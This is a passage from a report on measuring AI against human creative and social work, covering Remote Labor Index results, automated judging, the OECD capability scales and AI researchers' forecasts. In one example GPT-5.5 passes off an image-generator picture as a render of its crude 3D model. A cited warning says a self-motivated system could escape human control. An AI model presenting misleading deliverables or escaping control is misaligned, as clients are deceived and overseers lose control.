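A critic could also catch some of the simplest failures. At launch, 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. An agent that opens every file should notice both problems. A critic may help less with the 46% that judges marked down for poor quality, since an agent that recognises an amateurish drawing may still be unable to draw a better one. Many submissions had more than one problem, so these percentages don't show how many projects would have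 succeeded with a critic.

There is also good evidence that the models themselves improved. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the launch models but passed only 3.75% of projects. In July, GPT-5.5 passed 6.3% and Opus 4.8 passed 8.3%, with equal budgets and similar tools, while Fable 5 passed 15.8%. Fable 5's larger budget mostly offset its higher price, so it probably explains little of the gap between Fable 5 and the other two. Running Opus 4.6 with the July tools would show more clearly how much of the rise came from the tools.

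The same problem affects the November result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces lower prices than the previous version's, so the same budget would buy more work. A client deciding whether to hire a person doesn't need to know whether an improvement came from the model, the tools or the price, but anyone claiming a jump in ability does, because a change in tools can raise every new model's score at once.

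### Long projects are not harder for AI

Once agents had passed more projects, the Center for AI Safety could check whether they did worse on projects that took people longer. For the three models in the July update, success stayed about the same or rose slightly as human working time increased. A time horizon therefore makes no sense for this work, because it depends on success falling as tasks get longer.

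This is a stronger version of what Mertens and colleagues found for text-based tasks, where success fell only slightly with length. It is also more surprising, because the RLI covers whole projects and one bad part can ruin the result. Agents seem to fail more because a project needs something they can't do at all than because small errors add up. For example, a professional can sometimes transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models can't do it. A model might also take minutes to make a digital illustration that would take a person hours.

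The freelancers reported their own hours, sometimes long after finishing the work. But the hours correlate strongly with what clients paid, so they are unlikely to be mostly guesses. A bigger limitation is that GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects, too few to show much about how its success varies with project length. The pattern could also change as models improve, particularly if they learn the missing skills and small errors become the main reason for failure.

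### An automated judge that was too generous

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the threshold so that the agent passed about 3% of the work of four older models, as the human judges had, and then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

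| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

If the Center had relied on this judge, it would have reported a jump from about 3% to 18%, most of it false. Ability did improve, but the judge's errors also grew as the models changed, so this jump differs from those that all-or-nothing scoring produces.

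The tuning was always fragile, because the four older models had passed only about 32 projects between them. The Center's main explanation is that judging this work requires the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice, but an AI judge that is bad at using the software might not.

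The automated judge still ranked the models in a similar order to the human judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. It is therefore useful for checking whether a new agent is better than an old one. But it can't show how close either is to professional work, which is the harder part of deciding when AI has reached human level.

### Why GDPval puts AI near human level

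AI compares far better with professionals on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval than on the RLI. When Brand and Burnham reviewed both tests in February 2026, the best RLI score was about 4%. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro's work beat the human expert's in 60% of comparisons and tied in another 14%.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US economic output. A few of the occupations are in media, such as film and video editors, but more than half the tasks involve research, and the usual product is a document or spreadsheet. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to write up two investigators' findings on an insurance claim. Models are much better at this sort of work than at animation or 3D design.

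The RLI also excludes much of what AI does best. Mazeika and colleagues left out Upwork's main writing categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects and they would be little use for measuring progress. This is sensible for a test meant to stay useful for several years, but it lowered the starting score and made the later rise look steeper. If a quarter of the projects had been writing jobs, and agents had passed 70% of those throughout, the leading score would have risen from 19% to 48% instead of from 2.5% to 41%.

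Brand and Burnham also pointed to project length, since the average project takes a person 29 hours in the RLI and seven in GDPval. That explanation now looks weak, because agents do no worse on the longer RLI projects. The question judges answer may matter more. GDPval's experts say which of two pieces of work they prefer, while the RLI's judges fail anything a client would refuse. A report with a minor weakness can still tie in GDPval, but an advertisement with one unusable scene fails in the RLI. Neither test applies both questions to the same work, so it is hard to know how much this difference contributes.

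More recent GDPval results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version that the company Artificial Analysis runs. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 Elo points on the second edition of GDPval-AA. That score can't be compared with the professionals' 1,000 on the RLI. In the edition that Brand and Burnham describe, an AI judge compares models only with one another, so the scores rank the models but don't show whether any of them matches a person.

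The two tests also rank the newest models differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, even though Fable 5.2 passes almost twice as many of the RLI's multimedia projects. GDPval's 74% and the RLI's 4% were both reasonable measurements in the same month, but neither would have been a good estimate of AI's ability at creative work in general.

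### Clients, colleagues and messy files

Neither test covers the social side of these jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, without asking questions or getting feedback on a draft. Clients often work out what they want by seeing a draft they dislike. The RLI also excludes projects that require teamwork or talking to the client, such as tutoring.

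Like the MIT survey, both tests supply all the relevant information and little else, although that is fairly realistic for a freelancer. APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in the review, mixes the useful documents with irrelevant ones. The best model scored 30% on it in February, although its tasks take people only about two hours. The tasks come from banking, consulting and law and were deliberately made hard for AI, so the irrelevant documents are only one possible reason for the low score.

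Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly on these tests to change jobs before it eliminates them. A designer might spend less time drawing and more time writing briefs and checking the results, much as programmers already do with coding agents.

Epoch AI ran a more realistic test with 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. But Hong found that even newer models fall short of Epoch's standard for its employees.

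## The OECD's five-level scales for creativity and social interaction

An agent's score on the Remote Labor Index gives little idea of which abilities it still lacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to describe those abilities directly in its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025. The indicators divide AI's progress toward human ability into five levels in each of nine domains, including creativity and social interaction. They are the fullest official attempt to describe that progress in steps, but some of the steps seem to be in the wrong order, and the top ones depend partly on what a system is rather than what it can do.

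The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The levels are supposed to differ in kind, not just in degree. Ideally, each would have a test that both people and machines could take, but few such tests exist for creativity or social interaction, so the experts often relied on their own judgement.

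### Creativity: from copying to changing a field

Computer scientists Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi wrote the creativity scale. This table summarises the version in the OECD's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025).

| Level | What the AI does | Some of the OECD's example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes useful things by imitating people's work | Replace an ingredient in a recipe sensibly; compose a simple piece in a set metre and style |
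| 2 | Makes things that are useful and new | Paint a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters; write a story that blends genres |
| 3 | Makes things that are useful, new and surprising | Win a video game with an unexpected strategy; argue a point successfully in a political debate; compose an installation from art, music and interactive parts |
| 4 | Refines its work to suit the context, and is about as creative as the general population | Write a wedding speech; write a letter to a newspaper about a nation's mood after a sad event; write thoughtful journal entries |
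| 5 | Chooses its own projects for its own reasons, and matches world-class creators | Design a fashion style that dominates the market; write an autobiographical book that is an international bestseller and wins critical acclaim |

The OECD put the best AI systems of November 2024 at level 3 for creativity, but its chapters differ on which systems reached that level. The chapter with the full scale describes the output of recent language models and image generators as novel and surprising. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, however, calls language models "typical level 2 systems" and gives AlphaZero as its example of level 3. AlphaZero is a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games but can't write stories.

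Surprise separates level 3 from level 2, and readers can rate it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people rate 100 human stories from an online collection and 100 stories by five language models, without telling them which were which. On a five-point scale, the human stories averaged 3.20 for surprise and the AI stories 3.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall creativity was also about equal, at 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. So if the human stories were surprising enough for level 3, the AI stories probably were too.

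A language model gave the same AI stories a perfect average of 5.00 for creativity. The OECD therefore can't keep its creativity ratings up to date just by asking a language model to judge new work.

### Is a wedding speech harder than a political debate?

The OECD says its levels are "ordered by difficulty", so anyone who can do level 4 tasks should also be able to do level 3 tasks. People don't fit this pattern. Many adults write thoughtful journal entries, a level 4 task, but far fewer could compose an installation that combines visual art, music and interactive parts, which is level 3.

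AI's history doesn't clearly support the order either. Chatbots were writing usable wedding toasts around the time GPT-4 was matching ordinary people in live debates. AI out-argued elite debaters later, but the OECD's example doesn't require that level of skill.

The OECD's wedding speech is demanding because the speaker has to select and link events from the couple's lives in a way that is funny, personal and appropriate, which rules out a generic toast. But much of the difficulty lies in getting the information. If a bridesmaid supplies six good anecdotes and says which topics to avoid, the remaining task is not much harder than writing a story at level 2. If the system has to collect the anecdotes from relatives itself, the task is harder, but the extra difficulty is mostly social.

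The order of the levels breaks down partly because levels 1 to 3 describe the product, while levels 4 and 5 also describe how the system works and what motivates it. A local reporter who patiently revises an obituary until it suits the family follows the process described in level 4 but may not produce anything surprising. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) distinguishes "functionalist" creativity, which concerns the qualities of the product, from "ontological" creativity, which concerns the process and the person behind it. Using a separate short scale for each would avoid the problem.

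The other cause is that the OECD ordered the levels by what machines find difficult. It put what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained at the top, and it acknowledges that this indirectly explains why all nine of its ratings were level 2 or 3. "Level 4" therefore means roughly "AI couldn't do this reliably in 2024". The experts' guesses about what AI would find hard are also inconsistent. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, a problem that disappears at level 5 on the knowledge scale. But the critical evaluation that should help prevent it appears at level 3 on the scale for metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and at level 5 on the language scale.

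### Does it matter why the system wrote the book?

Two AI systems could write the same bestselling book, word for word, one because a publisher asked and the other because it chose the subject for reasons of its own. Only the second could reach level 5. Applied strictly, this criterion would also exclude many human ghostwriters.

To explain why motives matter, Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research in which people did more creative work when they found a task interesting in itself, and argue that finding a problem encourages creativity more than being given one. They also observe that the most original output from language models tends to follow an original prompt, so the user has done some of the creative work.

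The point about prompts does concern performance, because a writer who can find a good subject does more of the job than one who needs a brief. This matters for the fiction experiments in which chatbots did well, since in several of them the researchers supplied the plot or detailed instructions. Researchers could test for this ability by giving a system no brief and asking readers to judge its choice of subject.

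Other parts of level 5 are much harder to test. Franceschelli and Musolesi think that real intentions require consciousness, which they believe current AI lacks. The OECD's technical report includes a draft indicator for consciousness, though the beta release left it out. A system could write several acclaimed bestsellers and still not reach level 5, because people disagree about whether it is conscious. Franceschelli and Musolesi also warn that a level 5 system with its own motives might prefer useless projects and could escape human control.

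### Social interaction: bodies, memories and identities

The social interaction scale, by Brian Scassellati and 13 colleagues, has seven dimensions. Three describe the social situation: whether the system has a body (embodiment), whether it remembers earlier encounters (social memory), and whether it has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communicating, handling emotions, perceiving other people and solving social problems.

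| Level | What the AI does | Some of the OECD's example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows fixed scripts | Detect that somebody is there |
| 2 | Remembers some events and detects emotion from tone and context | Recognise individuals; use past experience on a recurring problem |
| 3 | Reads body language, infers intentions and keeps a consistent personality | Take turns at an intersection; manage simple group dynamics |
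| 4 | Adapts its gestures and understands motives and roles in a group | Attract a waiter's attention; notice that a student has lost interest; decide when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Fits into any social setting, with unlimited memory and deep emotional understanding | Describe a scene from another person's perspective; learn new social norms |

The order of the levels is questionable here too. Most children can describe what someone across the table sees long before they can judge when to interrupt a group of adults.

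The OECD placed OpenAI's GPT-4o at level 2 on its social interaction scale. GPT-4o had strong social memory, but no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog, AIBO, was also at level 2. It had a body and a basic identity, but was much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. Because the two systems have the same rating, the scale doesn't show which would be better at a particular job, such as answering a helpline.

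In the five-minute Turing test, interrogators usually picked GPT-4.5, a slightly later OpenAI model, as the human when it had a persona. This doesn't necessarily conflict with a level 2 rating for such models, even though GPT-4.5 also had no body or lasting identity, because the test removes all three of the situational difficulties. The participants can't see each other, strangers have no earlier meetings to remember, and the persona prompt supplies an identity that only has to last five minutes. A system can be very good at this kind of social interaction and still be poor at most others.

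Scassellati and colleagues are also cautious about relying on people's impressions, because people tend to believe that an AI system is responding to them socially even when it isn't. The loneliness experiment with first-year students supports this caution, since the chatbot's greater show of empathy did not make students less lonely.

Whether a body counts as part of performance depends on the task. Attracting a waiter's attention requires one, but counselling people on a text helpline doesn't, and human counsellors still use their social skills when they type. For work done entirely in text, the requirement for a body measures the range of other situations a system could handle rather than how well it does that work.

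The rule for combining the dimensions can also create a jump in score. In one chapter, the OECD says that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some. In another, it requires only that a system reliably have most aspects of its level. Suppose a future chatbot scores 4 on five dimensions but 1 on both embodiment and identity. It is at level 1 if every dimension must reach the level, but at level 4 if only most must. If a company then puts the same model into a robot with a lasting personality, raising both low scores to 4, the system rises three levels at once under the first rule, even though its conversation hasn't improved.

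### Two years without a new rating

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, but in June 2026 its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page listed no new ratings, so the published levels described systems from November 2024. The newest publication, a working paper called *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), compares AI's levels with the levels that different occupations require. The gap between them is smallest for routine office work and largest for jobs that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions.

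Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that community and social service occupations have the largest gap, at 6.4, followed by law and education at 5.8. In the MIT survey, by contrast, AI did slightly better on community and social service tasks than on computing tasks. The results could both be right, because the survey's raters judged written answers, while the OECD tried to count everything a job demands, including dealing with clients in person.

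The gaps also depend on how coarse the levels are. According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical jobs into computing. New ratings could therefore make many occupations look suddenly exposed, even if AI had been improving steadily since 2024.

### DeepMind's percentiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems only on results, comparing them with people who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" AI is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for a particular kind of task, and a general version, for a wide range of tasks.

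By this standard a system needs neither a body nor motives, unless the task calls for them. The percentiles are also much clearer than a word like "surprising", as long as someone specifies the task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the original examples, which include Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso and the image generator DALL-E 2 as a narrow Expert. DALL-E 2 may well have made better pictures than 90% of people who can draw. But producing an attractive picture is only part of what a client pays a designer for, and in late 2025 the best agent still failed nearly all of the Remote Labor Index's projects.

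The OECD objects that "outperforms 100% of humans" is too abstract to measure in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to classing every system as either narrow or general and propose five levels of generality instead. DeepMind has since moved towards a profile, with Burnell and colleagues proposing to score a system separately on ten mental faculties, including social cognition, instead of giving it one overall level.

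### Ngo's t-AGI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a continuous scale in 2023. A system counts as a "t-AGI" if it outdoes most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time $t$ for each one. A one-minute AGI would have to outdo them at tasks such as justifying an opinion, a one-hour AGI at writing short articles and doing therapy, a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. Ngo expected time to matter because staying coherent over a long job is hard, and because long jobs are less like anything in a model's training.

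The time $t$ can mean either how long a task usually takes or how long experts are given to do the same task. Under the first meaning, the scale works only if AI does worse on longer tasks. In the MIT survey it did only slightly worse, and on the Remote Labor Index it did no worse. Under the second, researchers could ask speechwriters for a toast after ten minutes, an hour and a day, and find the point at which judges like the human and AI versions equally. Since people generally do better work with more time, the AI's win rate should fall as $t$ grows, even if long tasks are no harder for it than short ones. This would give a gradual measure of progress for work that has no right answer.

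### A good writer that can't run a project

The three approaches would give different results for a system that writes well but can't manage a long project. On the OECD's creativity scale, it might reach level 3, or level 4 if it adapts its work well to the occasion. Its weakness would appear only on other scales, such as metacognition, where level 5 includes managing long tasks that interfere with one another.

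DeepMind's levels would rate the system as perhaps an Expert at writing and an Emerging AGI overall. Those ratings would show that it isn't good at everything, but not that it struggles with long projects. Burnell and colleagues' profile would probably show that weakness as a low score for planning. Ngo's scale would show the time limit most directly, by rating the system as something like a one-hour AGI, but its skill at writing would be lost in the average of "most cognitive tasks".

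OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because there are results for it on both software and creative projects. The OECD's published ratings predate it, so its levels here are estimates. For creativity, it is at level 3 and arguably close to 4. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that agents built on language models already produce valuable, novel and surprising results, and that they can now evaluate and revise their own work, which is part of level 4. But the underlying model doesn't keep learning from what it makes. For social interaction, a strict examiner would rate Astra at level 2 because it lacks a body and a lasting identity, while one who considered only text might rate it higher.

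On DeepMind's levels, Astra is probably still an Emerging AGI, the label that Morris and colleagues gave Google's Bard chatbot in 2023. *From AGI to ASI*, written in June 2026, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be Competent AGI. Astra matched or beat the professional on only 21% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Although Astra is far more capable than Bard, an overall label doesn't reflect this until a system is competent at most tasks.

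Ngo's $t$ is the hardest to estimate. METR puts Astra's time horizon at about a working week, but that estimate comes mostly from software and research tasks, and succeeding half the time isn't the same as beating most experts. Astra passed so few of the freelance design and animation projects that $t$ for this work must usually be shorter than the time the professionals took. It could still be an hour or more, because an animator with only an hour to make the tree-care advertisement would probably have little to show, and Astra's video might be better even if the client would refuse to buy it.

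## Expert forecasts of bestsellers, hit songs and full automation

The OECD and DeepMind scales rate existing AI systems, while in forecasting surveys experts estimate when AI will reach a specific achievement, such as writing a bestselling novel. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest such surveys. In 2016, AI researchers thought an AI bestseller was 33 years away, and by 2023 they expected one to be possible within ten years. But these milestones are hard to check, because a hit depends on marketing and chart rules as well as on the song. Forecasts for full automation also differ by about 70 years depending on whether the question is about tasks or jobs.

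### What the researchers forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, answered in 2016 by 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the next two rounds, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

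Five of the milestones involve creative or social work:

- **Bestseller:** the AI's novel or story has to be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".
- **Hit song:** the song has to be "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and the system must produce the complete audio file.
- **Imitation:** the song has to be "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", for example to experienced listeners of Taylor Swift.
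- **Phone banking:** the AI has to match human operators, including on unusual requests, "without annoying customers more than humans".
- **History essay:** a high-school essay has to earn high grades and "pass plagiarism detectors".

A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded AI labs could reach it within a year if it chose to, so AI could meet the bestseller milestone without anyone publishing a book it wrote.

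Each respondent gave three estimates per milestone, such as the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. For single tasks in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues mostly plotted the results without giving numbers, so the table uses the limits they state in words.

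| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 2024 | Chart only | By 2033 |
| History essay | 2026 | Chart only | By 2033 |
| Imitation of an artist | 2027 | Chart only | By 2028 |
| Top 40 song | 2027 | Chart only | By 2033 |
| Bestseller | 2049 | Chart only | By 2033 |
| Machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations automatable | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

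Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. The forecast dates for 15 tasks had moved later, but the date for AI writing a bestseller had moved at least 16 years earlier. That date also moved more than any other task's between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among respondents who were asked for dates, the typical wait until AI had a 50% chance of writing a bestseller fell by about six years. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between those two surveys.

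The 2016 survey's forecast of 2049 for an AI-written bestseller was never very reliable, because only 27 people answered that question, compared with about 250 per task in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives 2059 for the same survey, probably because it combined individual answers differently. The paper's own survey, from late 2019, gave 2034, so three years before ChatGPT, researchers already expected an AI bestseller much sooner than they had in 2016.

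### An AI song at number 58

"Rubberz", a synthpop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, may be the nearest thing to an AI Top 40 hit. It had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by early August 2026, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026), which calls it the first AI-generated hit on that chart.

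Flexin and the song's producer have denied that AI generated it, but the evidence against them is fairly strong. Another producer, Medasin, showed that a program called Treblo could easily reproduce the vocal style and some of the lyrical themes. Medasin also showed that the name of one early audio file contained Treblo's former name. Treblo then released a tool for detecting its own output, which rated the song "very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. Its co-founder said that someone "appears to have used our model".

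A song at number 58 is outside the Top 40, but the survey's milestone is a song good enough to get there. Chart position depends on what else people are listening to that week, so the same number of streams could put a song at 58 in a busy week and higher in a quiet one. The 18-place gap is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can write a hit. I think a leading lab could probably meet this milestone now, a little ahead of the 2016 forecast.

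If the allegations are right, a person also wrote the prompts, chose this track over others and released it under the name of a rapper who already had an audience. The milestone allows this help. Several milestones that Grace and colleagues added in 2023, such as building a payment website, require the AI to work "without more input from humans", but those for songs and bestsellers don't.

A fair listening test is enough to judge whether AI has reached the imitation milestone, whether or not the song charts. In 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, and many listeners found it convincing. But a person had written and performed the song before software changed the voice, so it showed that AI could copy a singer's voice, which is a smaller achievement than composing a new song in that singer's style.

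### Books, prizes and essays

AI-written books have been on sale since at least 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, credited to a program called Racter, came out. Most of its appeal was that a computer had written it, so a publisher's decision to sell a book is weak evidence that the book is good.

A book's withdrawal from sale can be just as uninformative about how well AI writes. In 2023 Amazon removed several books that falsely carried the name of the writer Jane Friedman, who believed they were AI-generated. The false name was a reason to remove them however good they were.

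Literary prizes at least involve expert readers. Rie Qudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024 for a novel about a tower in Tokyo, then said that about 5% of the text came directly from ChatGPT. She had planned the book and written almost all of it herself, and the ChatGPT passages were mostly a chatbot character's replies. The prize is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could have written the rest.

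No novel with an acknowledged AI author seems to have made the New York Times bestseller list. AI can already beat trained writers in blind comparisons of short excerpts, but a bestseller has to hold a reader's interest for hundreds of pages.

| Milestone | Closest event | Who judged | Human help | Wording met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | "Rubberz", number 58 by August 2026 | Billboard, from listening and sales | Prompts, selection and a known artist's name | Not by chart position, though probably "good enough" |
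| Imitation of an artist | "Heart on My Sleeve", 2023 | Listeners, without a controlled test | A person wrote and performed it | No |
| Bestseller | Prize-winning novel with about 5% AI text, 2024 | A prize jury | Nearly all of the book | No |
| Phone banking | AI customer service | No common standard | Staff take difficult calls | Unclear |
| History essay | Essays by chatbots since late 2022 | Teachers | A prompt | Almost certainly |

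A bank could settle the phone banking question by assigning callers at random to a person or an AI, then comparing how many problems each solved and how annoyed the callers were. The sample would need many unusual requests, because an operator's judgement matters most in those.

Whether an AI has met the essay milestone depends partly on what counts as a plagiarism detector. In 2016 these detectors looked for copied text, which a chatbot's essay usually doesn't contain. Many schools now also use software that looks for AI writing. If that software counts, an essay that passed in 2023 could fail today.

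### How fame and chart rules change the result

In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a crime novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, under the name Robert Galbraith. It sold about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain in its first few months. Then a newspaper revealed that Rowling was the author, and within days the novel went to the top of the bestseller lists, although the book itself had not changed.

Likewise, an AI novel might become a bestseller if a celebrity put their name on it, even if an equally good AI novel by an unknown author had sold only 200 copies the year before. Newspapers would report that AI could now write bestsellers, although its writing ability had not improved.

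Chart rules can have the opposite effect. Barnett (2026) reports in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that ARIA, which compiles Australia's music charts, has decided to remove AI-generated tracks, although streaming services still carry them. Tate (2026) reports in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned* that the major record labels want similar bans around the world. If Billboard adopted such a ban, an AI song could be the most popular in the United States and never enter the Top 40, and a forecaster who relied on the chart would wrongly conclude that AI still couldn't write a hit.

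The new rules also match the survey's wording poorly. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) notes that they cover AI recordings but not AI-assisted songwriting. A singer's recording of an AI-written song could therefore chart, but it wouldn't count in the survey because Grace and colleagues require the system to produce the audio. An AI recording would count, but the rules would keep it off the chart.

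AI's share of new music is a more gradual measure, but it reflects how cheap AI music is to make, not whether people like it, and could reach 90% without a single AI hit. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of new releases were generated or assisted by AI, and that submitters had labelled about a third of those tracks as human-made. *Music industry fends off flood of AI music 'stealing' the charts* (News Radio KOTA, 2026) cites the streaming service Deezer's figure of about 44% of daily "downloads", which probably means tracks delivered to the service, not songs that listeners chose. AI's share of listening time, with fraudulent plays removed, would be a better guide to whether people like its music.

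### Every task or every job

Two of the survey questions are about a single point at which machines overtake people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption by employers, and both exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

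In 2016, the forecast for full automation of occupations was 77 years later than the one for tasks. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. By the definitions given, the gap should be small, because machines that do every task in a job better and more cheaply than people can do nearly all of the job.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about tasks (1,714 usable answers) and others about occupations (774). Because the survey assigned the questions at random, the gap probably comes from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups.

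Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 70-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs. One explanation they suggest is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain a gap this large only if many respondents expected something close to a catastrophe. In their preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about jobs, or may have predicted adoption despite instructions not to.

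The order of the questions looks more important to me. Respondents first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and then gave a date for full automation. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people who have been thinking about tasks in general.

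A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and each independently has a 50% chance of being automatable by 2050. A person who pictures a typical kind of work will answer 2050. But full automation depends on the slowest kind, and the chance that all ten are automatable by then is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. For an even chance of all ten, each would need a probability of $0.5^{1/10}$, or about 93%, which might take decades longer. The true effect is smaller because real kinds of work are not independent, since one advance can help with many of them.

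Respondents disagreed on which job that was. Most often they named work in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth (39). The AI researchers were more likely to pick jobs like their own than the creative jobs that Frey and Osborne had expected to last.

Answers to a third question support the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started in it. Extrapolating each person's rate of progress linearly gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. This is only a rough check, because a respondent's research area is much narrower than the whole economy.

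The type of estimate also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers from 2023.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
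| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

Rewording the question about tasks doubled the forecast time to a 50% chance, though the wording should have made no difference. People asked to name a year put that point 20 years away, while people asked to name a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

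Adamczewski also found that respondents were extremely divided about the automation of occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group thought full automation almost impossible and another thought it almost certain. The headline date of 2116 mostly reflects a balance between these groups, and probably few respondents would have chosen it.

Adamczewski therefore advises against reporting a single year. Combining both questions gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with a median of 2073. These figures hide wide disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The combined forecast summarizes the answers reasonably well, but it doesn't show which of the two inconsistent forecasts is wrong.

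### Ninety per cent of tasks

Zhang and colleagues asked 296 researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This threshold was less demanding than the 2016 one because it didn't require machines to do every task or to be cheaper. The answer was still 2060, two years later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 question, although the easier threshold should have brought the date forward.

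Respondents may picture the same event, a machine roughly as capable as a person, whatever percentage the question specifies. The two surveys also had different participants, which makes their results harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original "every task" question again, and their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The new date is 16 years later than the one for 90% of tasks, as one would expect for a harder target, but the group was small and the change in its forecast was not statistically significant.

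One clear advantage of a 90% threshold is that a single hard task can't delay reaching it. In the example with ten independent kinds of work, when there is a 50% chance that all ten can be automated, there is already an 86% chance that at least nine can.

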